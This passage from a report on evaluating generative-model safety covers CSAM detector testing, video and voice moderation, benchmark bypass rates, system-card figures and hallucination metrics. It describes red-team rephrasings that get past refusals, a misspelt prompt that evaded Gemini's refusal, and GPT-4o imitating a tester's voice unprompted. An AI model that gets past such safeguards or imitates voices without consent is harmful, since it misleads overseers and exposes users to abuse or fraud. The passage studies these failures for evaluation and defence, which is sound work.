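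ROOST is similarly positive, and highlights other weaknesses that OpenAI disclosed, including poorer results on the youngest children and no testing on video. ROOST has an interest here, since its moderation tool, Coop, included OpenAI's classifier at launch, and its president, Camille François, co-wrote both articles on model cards. But the case for publication holds regardless, because a company that knows where its classifier is weak can lower the threshold or send more of those images to human reviewers.

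François and colleagues respond to the objection that publishing a detector's weaknesses helps offenders evade it. They argue that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a service should have several layers of defence so that getting past one is not enough. This is a persuasive case for publishing summary figures, such as recall by group, but a weaker one for publishing exactly which pictures get through.

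Wilde has a more basic objection to the EU's proposed regulation on child sexual abuse, which would use such tools. The proposal treats matching known images and detecting unknown ones as versions of the same activity, although an analyst has already confirmed what a known image shows and only a model's estimate is available for an unknown one. It would also send more referrals to prosecutors who are already at capacity. OpenAI's results support the distinction between known and unknown images, since even among fal's high-confidence flags, reviewers did not confirm 28% as new CSAM.

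### Testing detectors in a closed facility

OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks in its card, and François and colleagues describe how one could work. A trusted organisation such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation would keep a set of verified images on a secure server. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive results broken down by type of content and demographic group, without seeing any images. This would allow the first fair comparison between products. ROOST has started research into the accuracy of these tools.

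A server of this kind would measure how well a classifier recognises images that investigators have already found, but not how often a generator produces new ones.

### Testing generators indirectly

A developer can lawfully measure how often a generator produces sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it draws children in ordinary scenes. A generator that can do both may be able to combine them. Reliable refusal of all sexual content offers some reassurance. But a service that allows adult nudity depends on its ability to judge apparent age, and separate tests don't show whether it can do so when a request combines the two.

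The developer can also disconnect the generator, so that no images are created, and send written requests to the prompt layer. This measures how many requests the layer refuses. The test doesn't measure what the generator would draw if a request got through, or whether the image layer would catch the resulting image.

### What the law allows

According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), it is illegal in the US to red team a model (deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses) with CSAM, even simulated CSAM. OpenAI supports a New York bill that it says would clearly protect companies' responsible efforts to detect and reduce such content. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI also asks US states to extend their CSAM laws to AI-generated and altered images. That would help prosecutors, but without an exception for testing, it would also widen the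 range of images that testers may not make. OpenAI has an interest in its own legal protection, but the difficulty it describes is real.

A 2011 EU directive requires member states to punish people who produce or possess CSAM "without right", including realistic computer-generated images. The words "without right" allow national defences, for example for scientific work, so a tester's legal position depends on the country. The EU's ban on nudification apps requires reliable safeguards against CSAM, but that requirement does not itself permit testers to try to generate it.

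In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can generate CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. Testing by anyone else would remain illegal.

Every failure that authorised testing finds is a new illegal image that someone may have to look at. A test of 3,000 requests, about the number needed to show a failure rate below 0.1%, would produce about 30 such images if the true rate were 1%. A tester can limit the number of images by stopping after the first few failures, which is enough to show that the safeguards need work but not to measure the failure rate precisely.

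## Checking video, speech and combinations of media

A ten-second video at 24 frames a second contains 240 pictures and usually comes with sound. Clips of 15 to 30 seconds with generated audio had become standard by November 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). The detectors described so far examine one picture at a time, but a company can check a video by running one on some of its frames.

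### Sampling frames

Checking every frame is expensive, so a simple video check takes frames at regular intervals and blocks the clip if it flags any of them. If the violative content lasts d seconds and the check takes f frames a second, the chance that at least one frame lands on it is

chance = d × f, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose nudity appears for half a second in a ten-second clip, and a classifier checks frames sampled at regular intervals. Sampling one frame a second captures the nudity only half the time, while sampling two always captures it in one frame and sampling four always captures it in two. If the classifier recognises 90% of frames that show nudity and its errors are independent, it catches 45% of such clips at one frame a second, 90% at two and 99% at four.

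More frames also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a share F of acceptable frames, independently of each other, then with n frames per clip it wrongly flags this share of acceptable clips:

1 − (1 − F)^n

A ten-second clip checked at four frames a second gives 40 frames. With F at 0.1%, the check wrongly flags about 4% of acceptable ten-second clips and about 11% of acceptable 30-second clips. These rates are close to the worst case, because neighbouring frames look alike and a classifier that misjudges one will often misjudge the next. If the classifier classified all 40 frames of each ten-second clip the same way, it would wrongly flag only 0.1% of acceptable clips. The real rate for ten-second clips lies between 0.1% and 4%, and an operator has to measure it on whole clips.

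One remedy is to block a clip only when two frames in a row are flagged. If the mistakes on each frame were independent, false alarms would fall from 4% of clips to about 0.004%, and the check would catch 81% of the half-second cases instead of 99%. The real drop in false alarms would be much smaller because mistakes repeat on similar frames.

### Judging the whole clip

Even a perfect classifier gets no information about the order of frames if it looks at each one separately. For example, a clip might show a man crushing pills into a glass of wine and, a few seconds later, handing the glass to a woman who hasn't seen him do it. An early frame shows pills and a glass, and a later one shows two people having a drink. A policy against showing people how to drug someone would apply only to the sequence.

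A vision-language model can judge the sequence of frames. It receives all the sampled frames at once, timestamped, along with the policy, and can also take a transcript of the sound. OpenAI used a model of this general type, alongside ordinary classifiers, to examine finished videos from Sora 2, its 2025 video generator.

These models sample frames too, because every frame adds to the computation. If a model represents each frame with 250 vectors, 40 frames take 10,000. Sampling can miss fast events. For example, lights that flash more than three times a second can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, but a model that samples four frames a second receives only images of a room that is sometimes bright and sometimes dark. A simple program that compares the brightness of every frame with the next would detect this flashing better than a large model.

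Movement can also add meaning that still pictures lack. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Tech Report* warns that a video may exaggerate people's gestures in a way that reinforces stereotypes. It also describes a user who innocently asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore. The prompt gives no grounds for blocking it, so only a check on the output could catch the gore.

### Benchmarks for video generators

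T2VSafetyBench, one of the earlier benchmarks, has 14 categories of unsafe requests, all in text. Because many generators now also accept a picture to start from, *ConceptGuard* (2025) added pictures to 695 of the benchmark's prompts, so that the text, the picture or both could be unsafe. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) also tests requests that come with a starting frame.

*VMDT* (2025) tested four open video generators and one closed one with harmful requests, some plain and some rephrased into more complicated scenes. It reports how often a request got past the system's refusals (the bypass rate) and how often the result was a harmful video. Luma's generator was the safest overall, but bypass rates were still high for physical harm and for "temporal risk", which is harm that develops over time.

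The rephrased requests produced fewer harmful videos, but *VMDT* attributes this mostly to the generators' failure to depict such complicated scenes. A low rate of harmful output can therefore come from a weak generator, and a later model that follows instructions better may produce more harmful videos on the same test even if its safeguards haven't changed. The judge model's labels also add some noise. Its agreement with people was 0.91 on harmful beliefs but only 0.82 on offensive content, so small differences between generators on offensive content mean little.

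*TrajShield* (2026) ran unsafe requests collected from real use through several video generators, including Veo and Sora. At least one of its examples came from SafeWatch, a project that built a guard model for video. Between 20% and 48% of the requests led to an unsafe video, depending on the generator. With *TrajShield*'s own defence, which tries to remove the unsafe elements and still deliver a plausible video, the rate fell below 6% for every generator and to zero for Veo and Sora. Defences usually perform best in tests by their own developers, but the reduction is large.

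### What companies report about their own video checks

OpenAI published both recall and wrongful blocks for Sora 2, which it did not do for its 2026 image models. It ran thousands of adversarial prompts from its red-teaming through a version of the generator trained to comply with any request, then tested whether the output checks blocked the unsafe videos and let the benign ones through.

| Policy area | Unsafe videos blocked | Benign videos wrongly blocked |
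|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The self-harm check had the fewest misses and the most wrongful blocks, so its threshold seems to have been deliberately strict. Strictness doesn't explain why the checks did better on extremism than on violence in both columns, so violence seems to be the harder category. The benign videos apparently came from the same adversarial prompts, so ordinary users would probably have had fewer videos blocked than these figures suggest.

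The miss rates in this table, 0.3% to 4.9%, are not comparable with *TrajShield*'s 20–48%, because OpenAI measured the share of unsafe videos that its check missed, while *TrajShield* measured the share of requests that ended in an unsafe video.

Sora 2 also checked for consent, which can't be determined from a video's pixels. At launch it blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, which gave the system a record of who had agreed. But the figures describe a product that OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end of developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

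Google's more recent documents contain far less. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) reports no "safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1 but gives no figures, so an outsider can't tell how big a regression the tests could have detected. The same card reports to a tenth of a per cent how often the model won quality comparisons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the card for a model that makes and edits video, describes red-teaming by specialists and by software, and filters on the live product, but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card*, which covers an older model, says that testing found policy violations and that the company mitigated specific issues before launch.

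Runway, another maker of video generators, changed its policy in November 2026 to state that sword fights, shootouts and horror scenes are acceptable, according to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026). It was apparently responding to filmmakers who found its moderation inconsistent or too strict. Users can now report moderation mistakes, which gives Runway some evidence from real traffic about its false positives, meaning requests it wrongly blocks. The reports will undercount these false positives, since many people will just reword the request.

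All of these checks are part of a company's service. But according to gen-ai.news, at least one of the top three video generators in MarkTechPost's November 2026 ranking has downloadable weights. Whoever runs such a model decides whether to check its output.

### What a transcript leaves out

The easiest way to check speech is to transcribe it and run an existing text classifier on the transcript. This works well for much of what a policy forbids, such as spoken instructions for making a weapon. OpenAI checked Sora 2's audio this way.

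A transcript loses the speaker's tone, so "I know where you live" reads the same whether it is a threat or a friend offering a lift. It also loses the identity of the voice, so a speech by an actor and a fake of the same speech in a president's voice produce identical text. Most sounds other than speech disappear too, and a recording of screams or sexual moaning may produce almost no text. The speech recogniser also makes mistakes, which matter most if it mishears the one word that makes a sentence abusive.

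OpenAI's first voice mode for ChatGPT had a similar weakness. It passed speech through a transcriber, a language model and a speech synthesiser in turn, and information could get lost between them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Newer voice models process the sound directly. A guardrail can do so too, for instance by converting the sound into a picture of pitch against time and training a classifier on such pictures. That requires labelled recordings of sounds such as threats and screams, so a company that already has a good text classifier may be tempted to check the transcript instead.

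### Stopping output that has already begun

A check can block a finished clip before anybody sees it, but it can only cut short a live stream or spoken conversation, because the user receives the output while the system is still producing it.

McDowell's *Moderation in Real Time* (2026) describes how Runway prepared for live video:

1. Fast classifiers check the user's request and any uploaded picture.
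2. While the video streams, the system sends frames to a guard model, and it halts the stream if the model finds a violation.
3. Before the user can download or share the video, a final check covers the whole clip, because a frame that looks fine alone may not be fine in context.

The guard model is built on a Google model with 25.2 billion parameters, but only 3.8 billion are active for any one piece of input, so it runs about as fast as a small model. A review takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the check on the request stopped the worst content, but with borderline requests, prohibited content such as a bare breast sometimes appeared briefly before the stream stopped.

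A user is exposed to a violation until the next frame is sampled and reviewed. At four frames a second and half a second per review, that takes up to 0.75 seconds, or 18 frames of ordinary video. The half-second of nudity in the earlier example could be over before the block took effect. For very short violations, the live check mainly prevents what would have followed, and the last check stops the clip from spreading.

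A company could remove this exposure by showing everything three-quarters of a second late. Viewers of a stream might not notice, but the extra lag would be irritating in a conversation. People speak at roughly 2.5 words a second, so a half-second delay in blocking lets one or two words through. A live check also has to judge unfinished sentences, such as "I could kill", which may be the start of "I could kill for a coffee". Waiting for the rest of the sentence lets more through, but blocking sooner interrupts a lot of harmless talk.

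### GPT-Live

More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT by voice or dictation, according to OpenAI. Since July 2026 the voice feature has run on GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that the system checks both the user's and the model's speech during the conversation. If it detects something potentially unsafe, it can steer the model towards another answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help in text or, in higher-risk cases, end the conversation. The milder responses make false alarms less disruptive, since a slightly more cautious answer affects the user much less than a call being cut off.

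The card gives no recall or false positive rate for these live checks. Its two tables give scores for the model's answers, where 1.00 is best. One test uses recordings from users who agreed to share them, and the other uses prompts that OpenAI wrote from its policies and converted to speech. The table compares the larger new model, GPT-Live-1, with the Advanced Voice Mode it replaced.

| Area | Users' recordings, old | Users' recordings, new | Synthetic prompts, old | Synthetic prompts, new |
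|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The comparison favours the new model because OpenAI built the first test around cases that the old models had handled badly. If two equally good models each failed on a random 10% of prompts, then on the prompts where the first failed, it would score zero and the second would score 90%. OpenAI's selection was clearly looser than that, and the jump from 0.74 to 0.97 on illicit behaviour is probably not just a result of the selection. Some of the gains would still likely shrink on a fresh sample.

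The score for emotional reliance, where a user becomes dependent on the chatbot, improved on the synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on the recordings. The drop is not statistically significant, but it deserves attention because OpenAI describes real conversations as longer and more ambiguous than its synthetic prompts, and dependence presumably develops over many turns. OpenAI transcribed the recordings before generating the answers, so it is unclear how much the test covers tone of voice.

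ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers have had a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, since 15 October 2026, and developers got access on 20 November, Beijing time, according to *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. GPT-Live-1.1 has its own system card, so the scores above are for its predecessor.

### Imitated voices and copied music

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* disclosed that in 2024 GPT-4o, the company's first model to handle speech directly, shouted "No!" while talking with a tester and then, without being asked, continued in a voice like the tester's. A model that has learned to continue any kind of audio can also continue the user's side of a conversation.

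OpenAI's remedy was to allow only preset voices, recorded with professional actors, and to add a classifier that detects when the output departs from them, as The Decoder reported. The usual way to compare voices works like the CLIP filter for images, but with a vector that represents who is speaking and ignores the words. The system stops the output if it is too unlike the approved voice. This method is attractive because the company only has to recognise its own few voices and doesn't need a list of everyone who might be imitated.

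The classifier had a precision of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, according to All Things How, which relayed the card's figures. A detection ended the conversation. As with images, precision on a test set doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. If half the test clips were imitations and the classifier caught all of them, a precision of 0.96 would mean it wrongly flagged about 4% of normal clips. Ending that many normal conversations would have made the product unusable, so the test set or the live threshold was probably different.

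By 2026, voice imitation was less of a concern in OpenAI's own tests. Red-teamers tried GPT-Live without outer safeguards and found its behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default". ChatGPT offers nine preset voices, and since 31 July supported audio has carried a SynthID watermark, which helps people identify a recording afterwards. The developer version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, supports telephone calls, where an imitated voice could help a fraudster.

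Imitation is also a problem in video. Google's Gemini Omni Flash can change what people say in an existing video, but Google has restricted this ability while it works out how to offer it responsibly.

Music needs a different check, because there is no short list of approved songs. The GPT-4o card lists copyrighted content among the risks OpenAI evaluated. A service can compare generated audio with acoustic fingerprints of known recordings, just as hash matching finds known images. This finds copies of a recording but can easily miss a new performance of the same tune, which may still infringe the songwriter's copyright. A transcript would catch that only if the system also sang the original lyrics. Software can also compare melodies, but many songs share a few notes without infringing, so somebody must decide how much similarity to allow.

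### Acceptable parts that are harmful together

Suppose a video shows bottles of bleach and ammonia while a voice says, "Mix these two for extra shine." Mixing them releases toxic gas. Someone checking only the frames would see two ordinary cleaning products, and someone checking only the transcript would see a harmless-sounding sentence that names no chemical.

Many systems check each part separately and block the whole if either check flags a problem. *ConceptGuard* includes one such rule among the methods it compares. The rule misses the bleach video even when both checks work perfectly, because neither part breaks a policy on its own. Making the checks stricter would mostly block ordinary cleaning videos.

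Existing tests give only limited evidence about such cases. *SafeGen-Bench* gives the example of a starting frame showing hands next to a knife. The video is harmless if the prompt is about chopping vegetables, but not if it is about the hands stabbing their owner. An image guard gets the same frame both times, so it cannot distinguish the two. A text guard can, but only because the second prompt is violent by itself. When *SafeGen-Bench* tested Llama Guard on the prompts and LlavaGuard on the frames, both did well on self-harm, privacy and sexual content, and the text guard did better. *ConceptGuard*'s three scenarios also each contain at least one unsafe part, so a guard could score well on them without ever combining picture and text.

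A guard that receives both parts together at least has the necessary information. Llama Guard 4 caught three times as many images with a hidden harmful use when it also received the prompt, but it still missed more than half. Some of those prompts probably revealed the harmful use even without the image.

Training data may be part of the reason. Because Llama Guard 4 and similar models learned mostly from text, Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard on roughly equal numbers of texts, images and text-image pairs. But the unsafe questions among their 30,000 pairs came from a dataset in which every question is unsafe, and the added safe pairs came from a dataset for training models to describe pictures. A model could therefore learn to tell safe pairs from unsafe ones by the style of the question alone. Matched examples, like the ones Song and colleagues used to teach a guard to follow different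 policies, would prevent this. The line about extra shine would appear once with bleach and ammonia and once with vinegar and water, and the model would be credited only if it classified both correctly.

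## What it means for a picture or a mixed answer to be true

The checks described so far are for detecting harm. A test for falsehood measures an output's agreement with a source (faithfulness) or with facts about the world (factuality). A tester can also measure its agreement with the user's request (prompt fidelity). An output can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Three comparisons with different results

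On 27 October 1989 the cover of *Newsday*, a New York newspaper, showed eighteen fighter jets taking off in formation. According to *How to Do Things with Pictures* (Mitchell, 1994), the take-off never happened. Someone had copied a single jet that was landing, turned its nose upward and pasted it in repeatedly. A model that captioned the cover "Eighteen jets take off in formation" would describe the picture accurately but make a false claim about the event.

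A model's answer can also be true of an event but unfaithful to the picture the model was given. A photograph from 5 May 1920 shows Lenin addressing a meeting with Trotsky beside him, and a later version has Trotsky removed. This mismatch would occur if a model received the later version and reported that Trotsky was standing beside Lenin.

A model that answers from memory in this way will often be wrong about both. In an example from *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model shown a drone with eight propellers answers that it has four. The model might have relied on the fact that typical drones have four, miscounted, or followed a misleading remark in the question. To separate these causes, *VTK-Bench* uses 300 test items in which the picture, the accompanying text and common knowledge each support a different answer. Most of the 11 open models tested relied wrongly on common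 knowledge more often than on the misleading text.

An image can also match a false request exactly. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial generators to present 1,000 false claims about real people, places and events, each in ten formats that people tend to trust, such as a newspaper or textbook page. On average, more than 70% of the requests produced an image that faithfully depicted the false claim. Two of the generators, from OpenAI and Google, had identified every claim as false when asked directly, so an inability to recognize false claims doesn't explain their results. Ye and colleagues conclude that current safeguards check an image's visual content but not the claim it presents.

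Conversely, a teacher might ask for a spot-the-mistake exercise: a diagram of the heart with two vessels swapped. If the generator draws the heart correctly, the diagram is true but doesn't meet the request.

Researchers use "factuality" and "faithfulness" inconsistently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some authors measure factuality against world knowledge, while others measure it against the source document, which makes it the same as faithfulness. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) uses "factuality" for agreement with an image. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) uses "faithfulness" both for a description that fits its picture and for a picture that fits its prompt, so a perfect rendering of a false claim would count as faithful. It is clearer to separate these two uses, because a photograph, unlike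 a prompt, can be evidence of what happened. To interpret a "faithfulness score", a reader has to know what the testers compared the output with.

### What a picture asserts

Measuring factuality requires a claim, and it isn't obvious that a picture contains one. The art historian Ernst Gombrich held that calling a picture true makes no more sense than calling a statement red. A tester who took this view would check only the captions and labels, as text. That takes little work, but it misses the error in a heart diagram with the labels "aorta" and "pulmonary artery" swapped, because both labels correctly name real vessels and only their placement is wrong.

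The philosopher John G. Bennett, whom Mitchell quotes, argues that a picture and its label can be true or false together, because the label works like the subject of a sentence and the picture like its predicate. He imagines a postcard of a sunny beach and a modern hotel with the words "Diddle Beach" on it, when the real Diddle Beach is all sharp rocks. Neither the picture nor the name would have misled anyone on its own. For a labelled diagram, the tester should therefore check each label together with the part it points to.

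Others think that a picture can be true without any words. Hyman (2021), in *Truth and Truthfulness in Painting*, argues that a painting is true to the extent that things are as it represents them. He considers Goya's portrait of the Duke of Wellington more truthful than Sir Thomas Lawrence's, and notes that Gombrich himself praised the painter John Constable for wanting "nothing but the truth". If truth in pictures comes in degrees, a test should give partial credit. But everyone agrees whom the two portraits are meant to show, whereas a generated picture of "a general" has no such subject unless somebody supplies one.

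The context often supplies a picture's subject, and it also determines what kind of claim the picture makes. As Mitchell notes, the accompanying text can turn a constructed image into a report of something that happened, a prediction of how a finished building will look, or an illustration of what might have been. Even an unaltered photograph can be used to make a false claim when it is published with text that misrepresents it, as *Fact-Checking Meets Fauxtography* (2019) describes. Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023), in *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, explain such cases by separating what a picture shows from the scene someone uses it to report on. For example, an old photo of a flooded street accurately shows the old flood but is false when used to report today's.

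A picture of a dragon over a castle makes almost no factual claim, because no viewer takes it as a report. Viewers do take a map as a claim about where every road and border on it lies, an infographic as a claim that its numbers are correct, and a news-style photo as a claim that an event took place in front of a camera. Generated images weaken that last kind of claim even when they are accurate. Hyska argues in *The politics of past and future* that realistic synthetic media make people less able to show one another things, although they may give people more ways to tell one another things.

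Measurement takes the most work under the context view. A tester has to state how each image would be used, for example as an illustration in a school history book, and then ask people what a reader would conclude from it. The people asked will sometimes disagree. The extra work seems unavoidable because the same picture of a giant wave hitting a city can be used in a harmless film poster or a false news report.

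### Gemini's soldiers and garbled lettering

In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after launching it. One user had asked for a picture of a German soldier in 1943, and Gemini refused. When the user tried again with "soldier" misspelt, it returned several images of people of colour in German uniforms, the Bangkok Post reported.

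These images arguably met the literal request, since they showed people in German uniform. Google still called some of Gemini's images inaccurate, which assumes that pictures, like words, can be false. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range is clearly wrong. When a request names a country and a year, a varied set of soldiers suggests that the army looked like that, whereas a varied set of dog walkers makes no false claim about anyone.

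The mistake is easier to see in a set of images than in any one of them. A single picture of an imaginary soldier is hard to call false, because one such soldier might have existed, so a tester who scores images one at a time could miss the problem. Testing only for balance could even reward it. T2ISafety's fairness score compares a set of images with an even split between groups, so an evenly mixed set of 1943 German soldiers would get the best possible result.

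Garbled lettering is difficult for a different reason. Invented characters make no claim, so they are neither true nor false. National Taiwan Ocean University's *Common AI Drawing Error Scenarios* lists misspelled words, reversed text and meaningless symbols among the common faults of generated images, with Japanese restaurant signs and a water-cycle diagram as examples. Meaningless symbols may hardly matter on a sign in the background of a street scene, but in the water-cycle diagram they leave the reader without the name of a stage. A test that counts only false claims would not record this as an error.

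Partly readable text is harder to classify. Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* discusses a picture of books with "Jonis Joyce" and "Tohi Morrison" on their spines. Someone who knows James Joyce and Toni Morrison will see misspellings, while someone else may think these are real authors. A user who can't read the language on a poster can't tell nonsense from a wrong date, so the tester needs a rater who reads that language.

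It also helps to count illegible text separately from false text. As a generator gets better at spelling, some of its nonsense will become readable but false statements, so its count of false claims could rise. Readable mistakes can also do more damage. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Posters Cause Misinformation for 'Singer 2026'* (2026) reports that realistic AI-generated posters with a false line-up for the Chinese music show *Singer 2026* misled fans and even artists, and prompted official denials, which posters with illegible names could not have done.

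### Splitting a mixed answer into parts

Suppose a model writes a travel guide which says that a lighthouse dates from 1890 and has red and white bands. Next to the text is a generated picture of the lighthouse with black and white bands. A tester can divide this answer into three kinds of unit:

- Text claims: the lighthouse dates from 1890, and its bands are red and white.
- Depicted claims: its bands are black and white.
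- The match between text and picture: they disagree about the colour.

A tester can check whether the text and picture match without knowing anything about the real lighthouse, and the mismatch proves that at least one of them is wrong. Agreement would prove much less, because both could contain the same mistake. A mismatch may also not be visible. If a true report of today's flood appears beside a genuine photo of an earlier flood, the two may look consistent, and the tester has to know when the photo was taken to find the error.

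A judge model can do part of this work. *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives an instruction for deciding whether a caption fits an image. The judge checks every visual claim, such as those about objects, numbers, colours, actions and positions. "Two dogs" means exactly two. If any claim is wrong or the judge can't confirm it, the caption fails. The judge ignores non-visual facts, such as history, and allows the caption to leave out details in the image. The caption about the *Newsday* jets would correctly pass as faithful to the image, so this rule can't measure factuality.

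Pictures are harder to split into claims than sentences because they don't contain a fixed number of them. Mitchell observes that any photograph could serve as evidence that indefinitely many things were absent, for instance that Elvis Presley was not with Lenin in May 1920. An error rate per claim therefore depends on who lists the claims. Testers can reduce the problem by writing a fixed list of questions before they generate any images.

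### Four hallucination rates from the same ten outputs

Testers can agree on every error and still report very different hallucination rates. Suppose they ask a model to describe ten photographs. It describes eight and declines the other two because they are too blurry.

| Outputs | Number | Objects named | Invented objects | Claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
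| Short, with one error each | 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Long, with several errors | 1 | 6 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Declined | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 6 |

An invented object also counts as a wrong claim, because the output includes the claim that it is there. The other four wrong claims are about things like colours and positions.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per object | Invented objects / objects named | 2/20 = 10% |
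| Per claim | Wrong claims / all claims | 6/40 = 15% |
| Per response | Outputs with any error / all outputs | 3/10 = 30% |
| Per attempted answer | Outputs with any error / outputs that were not refusals | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The per-object rate, which the caption metric CHAIR uses, misses wrong colours, numbers and positions. The per-claim rate includes them, and testers can calculate it over all claims together or calculate it for each response and then average the results. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) use the second method in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*. For the eight answers here, it gives 11% instead of 15%, because the long answer counts no more than a short one.

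The per-response rate penalises long answers. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 3 claims contains an error 14% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims does 64% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found this effect with Google's Gemini models, which gave long answers and scored badly when measured per response. Measured per claim, they were not substantially more likely to make things up than OpenAI's GPT models.

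Their per-response rate can also miss new kinds of hallucination. It compares each response with a list of accepted answers and a list of known wrong ones, and by the published formula, a response that resembles neither list counts as free of hallucination.

A per-claim rate suits comparisons between models that write at different lengths, but a model can lower it by adding safe claims, such as that the sky is blue. The per-response rate is more relevant to a patient who will act on a whole leaflet, because one wrong dose is enough to cause harm. None of the four rates reflects how serious an error is, so Zhou and colleagues also weight each question by its risk, from 1 to 5. If a model gets nine questions of risk 1 right and one of risk 5 wrong, its unweighted error rate is 10% and its weighted error rate is 5/14, or 36%.

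### When the model declines to answer

Declining affects each of the four rates differently. The next table shows what the rates would be if the model in the example had also declined to give the long answer, or had instead declined to give one of the short correct ones.

| Rate | Original | Also declines the long answer | Also declines a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per object | 10% | 7% | 11% |
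| Per claim | 15% | 10% | 16% |
| Per response | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Per attempted answer | 37.5% | 29% | 43% |

Declining more often never raises the per-response rate, and a model that declines every question gets a perfect score of zero. The other three rates fall if the model declines questions on which it would have done worse than average, and rise if it declines questions on which it would have done better. If it declines everything, these three rates are undefined because the denominator is zero. Testers should therefore publish the share of questions the model answered alongside any of these rates.

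Sometimes a model should decline to answer. Zhou and colleagues include a category of questions that a model ought to refuse, and all five versions of the open model LLaVA they list failed on 100% of them. A single refusal rate would combine correct refusals of such questions with mistaken ones, such as refusing to describe a clear photo.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by rejecting too many statements. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 9,990 images from the Middle East and North Africa with one true statement and two plausible false ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of images for which the model accepted a false statement, out of those for which it accepted the true one. The table shows results for questions in Arabic dialects. The last column, the share of images with all three statements judged correctly, can be calculated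 from the other two columns.

| Model | True statements accepted | Hallucination rate | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar-Oryx | 71% | 15% | about 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 88% | 17% | about 73% |
| AIN | 97% | 79% | about 20% |

Fanar-Oryx has the lowest hallucination rate of the three models, but it rejected 29% of the true statements, and Qwen3-VL-32B judged far more images entirely correctly. AIN accepted the most true statements, but it also accepted most of the false ones.

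## Measuring hallucination in text about images, audio and video

To compute a hallucination rate over thousands of descriptions, researchers need software that can find the false parts. The first widely used measure counted only objects that a description mentioned but the picture did not contain. Later measures removed ways a model could score well without describing the picture correctly. The scores from before 2025 come from models that are now obsolete and are included here only to show how the measures behave.

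### Counting invented objects

In 2018, researchers scored automatic captions mainly by how closely the wording matched captions written by people. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an error this method misses. One system described a woman talking on a phone and sitting on a bench, but the photo contained no bench. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of wording similarity. Another system's correct caption, which mentioned only the woman and the phone, scored 0.54.

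Their own measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), compares the objects in a caption with the objects in the picture. It has two versions:

CHAIRi = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose one caption names five objects and another names three, and one of the eight does not appear in its image. CHAIRi is then 1/8 (12.5%), and CHAIRs is 1/2 (50%).

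The photos come from MSCOCO, a public collection in which people have outlined and labelled objects of 80 types. Software converts each word of a caption to the singular and matches it to a type using a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It treats "hot dog" as one item to avoid counting a dog. An object counts as present if someone outlined it or if a human caption mentions it. With only one of these sources, correct captions would look like hallucinations, because the outlines cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and human captions leave many objects out.

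CHAIR showed that training for a better wording score could make captions less accurate. Training the TopDown captioning system to maximise one such score, CIDEr, raised that score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

The measure doesn't cover anything outside the 80 types. A caption can mention a violin that isn't in the image without penalty, because no musical instrument is on the list. A caption such as "a pleasant scene" gets a perfect CHAIRs score because it names no objects.

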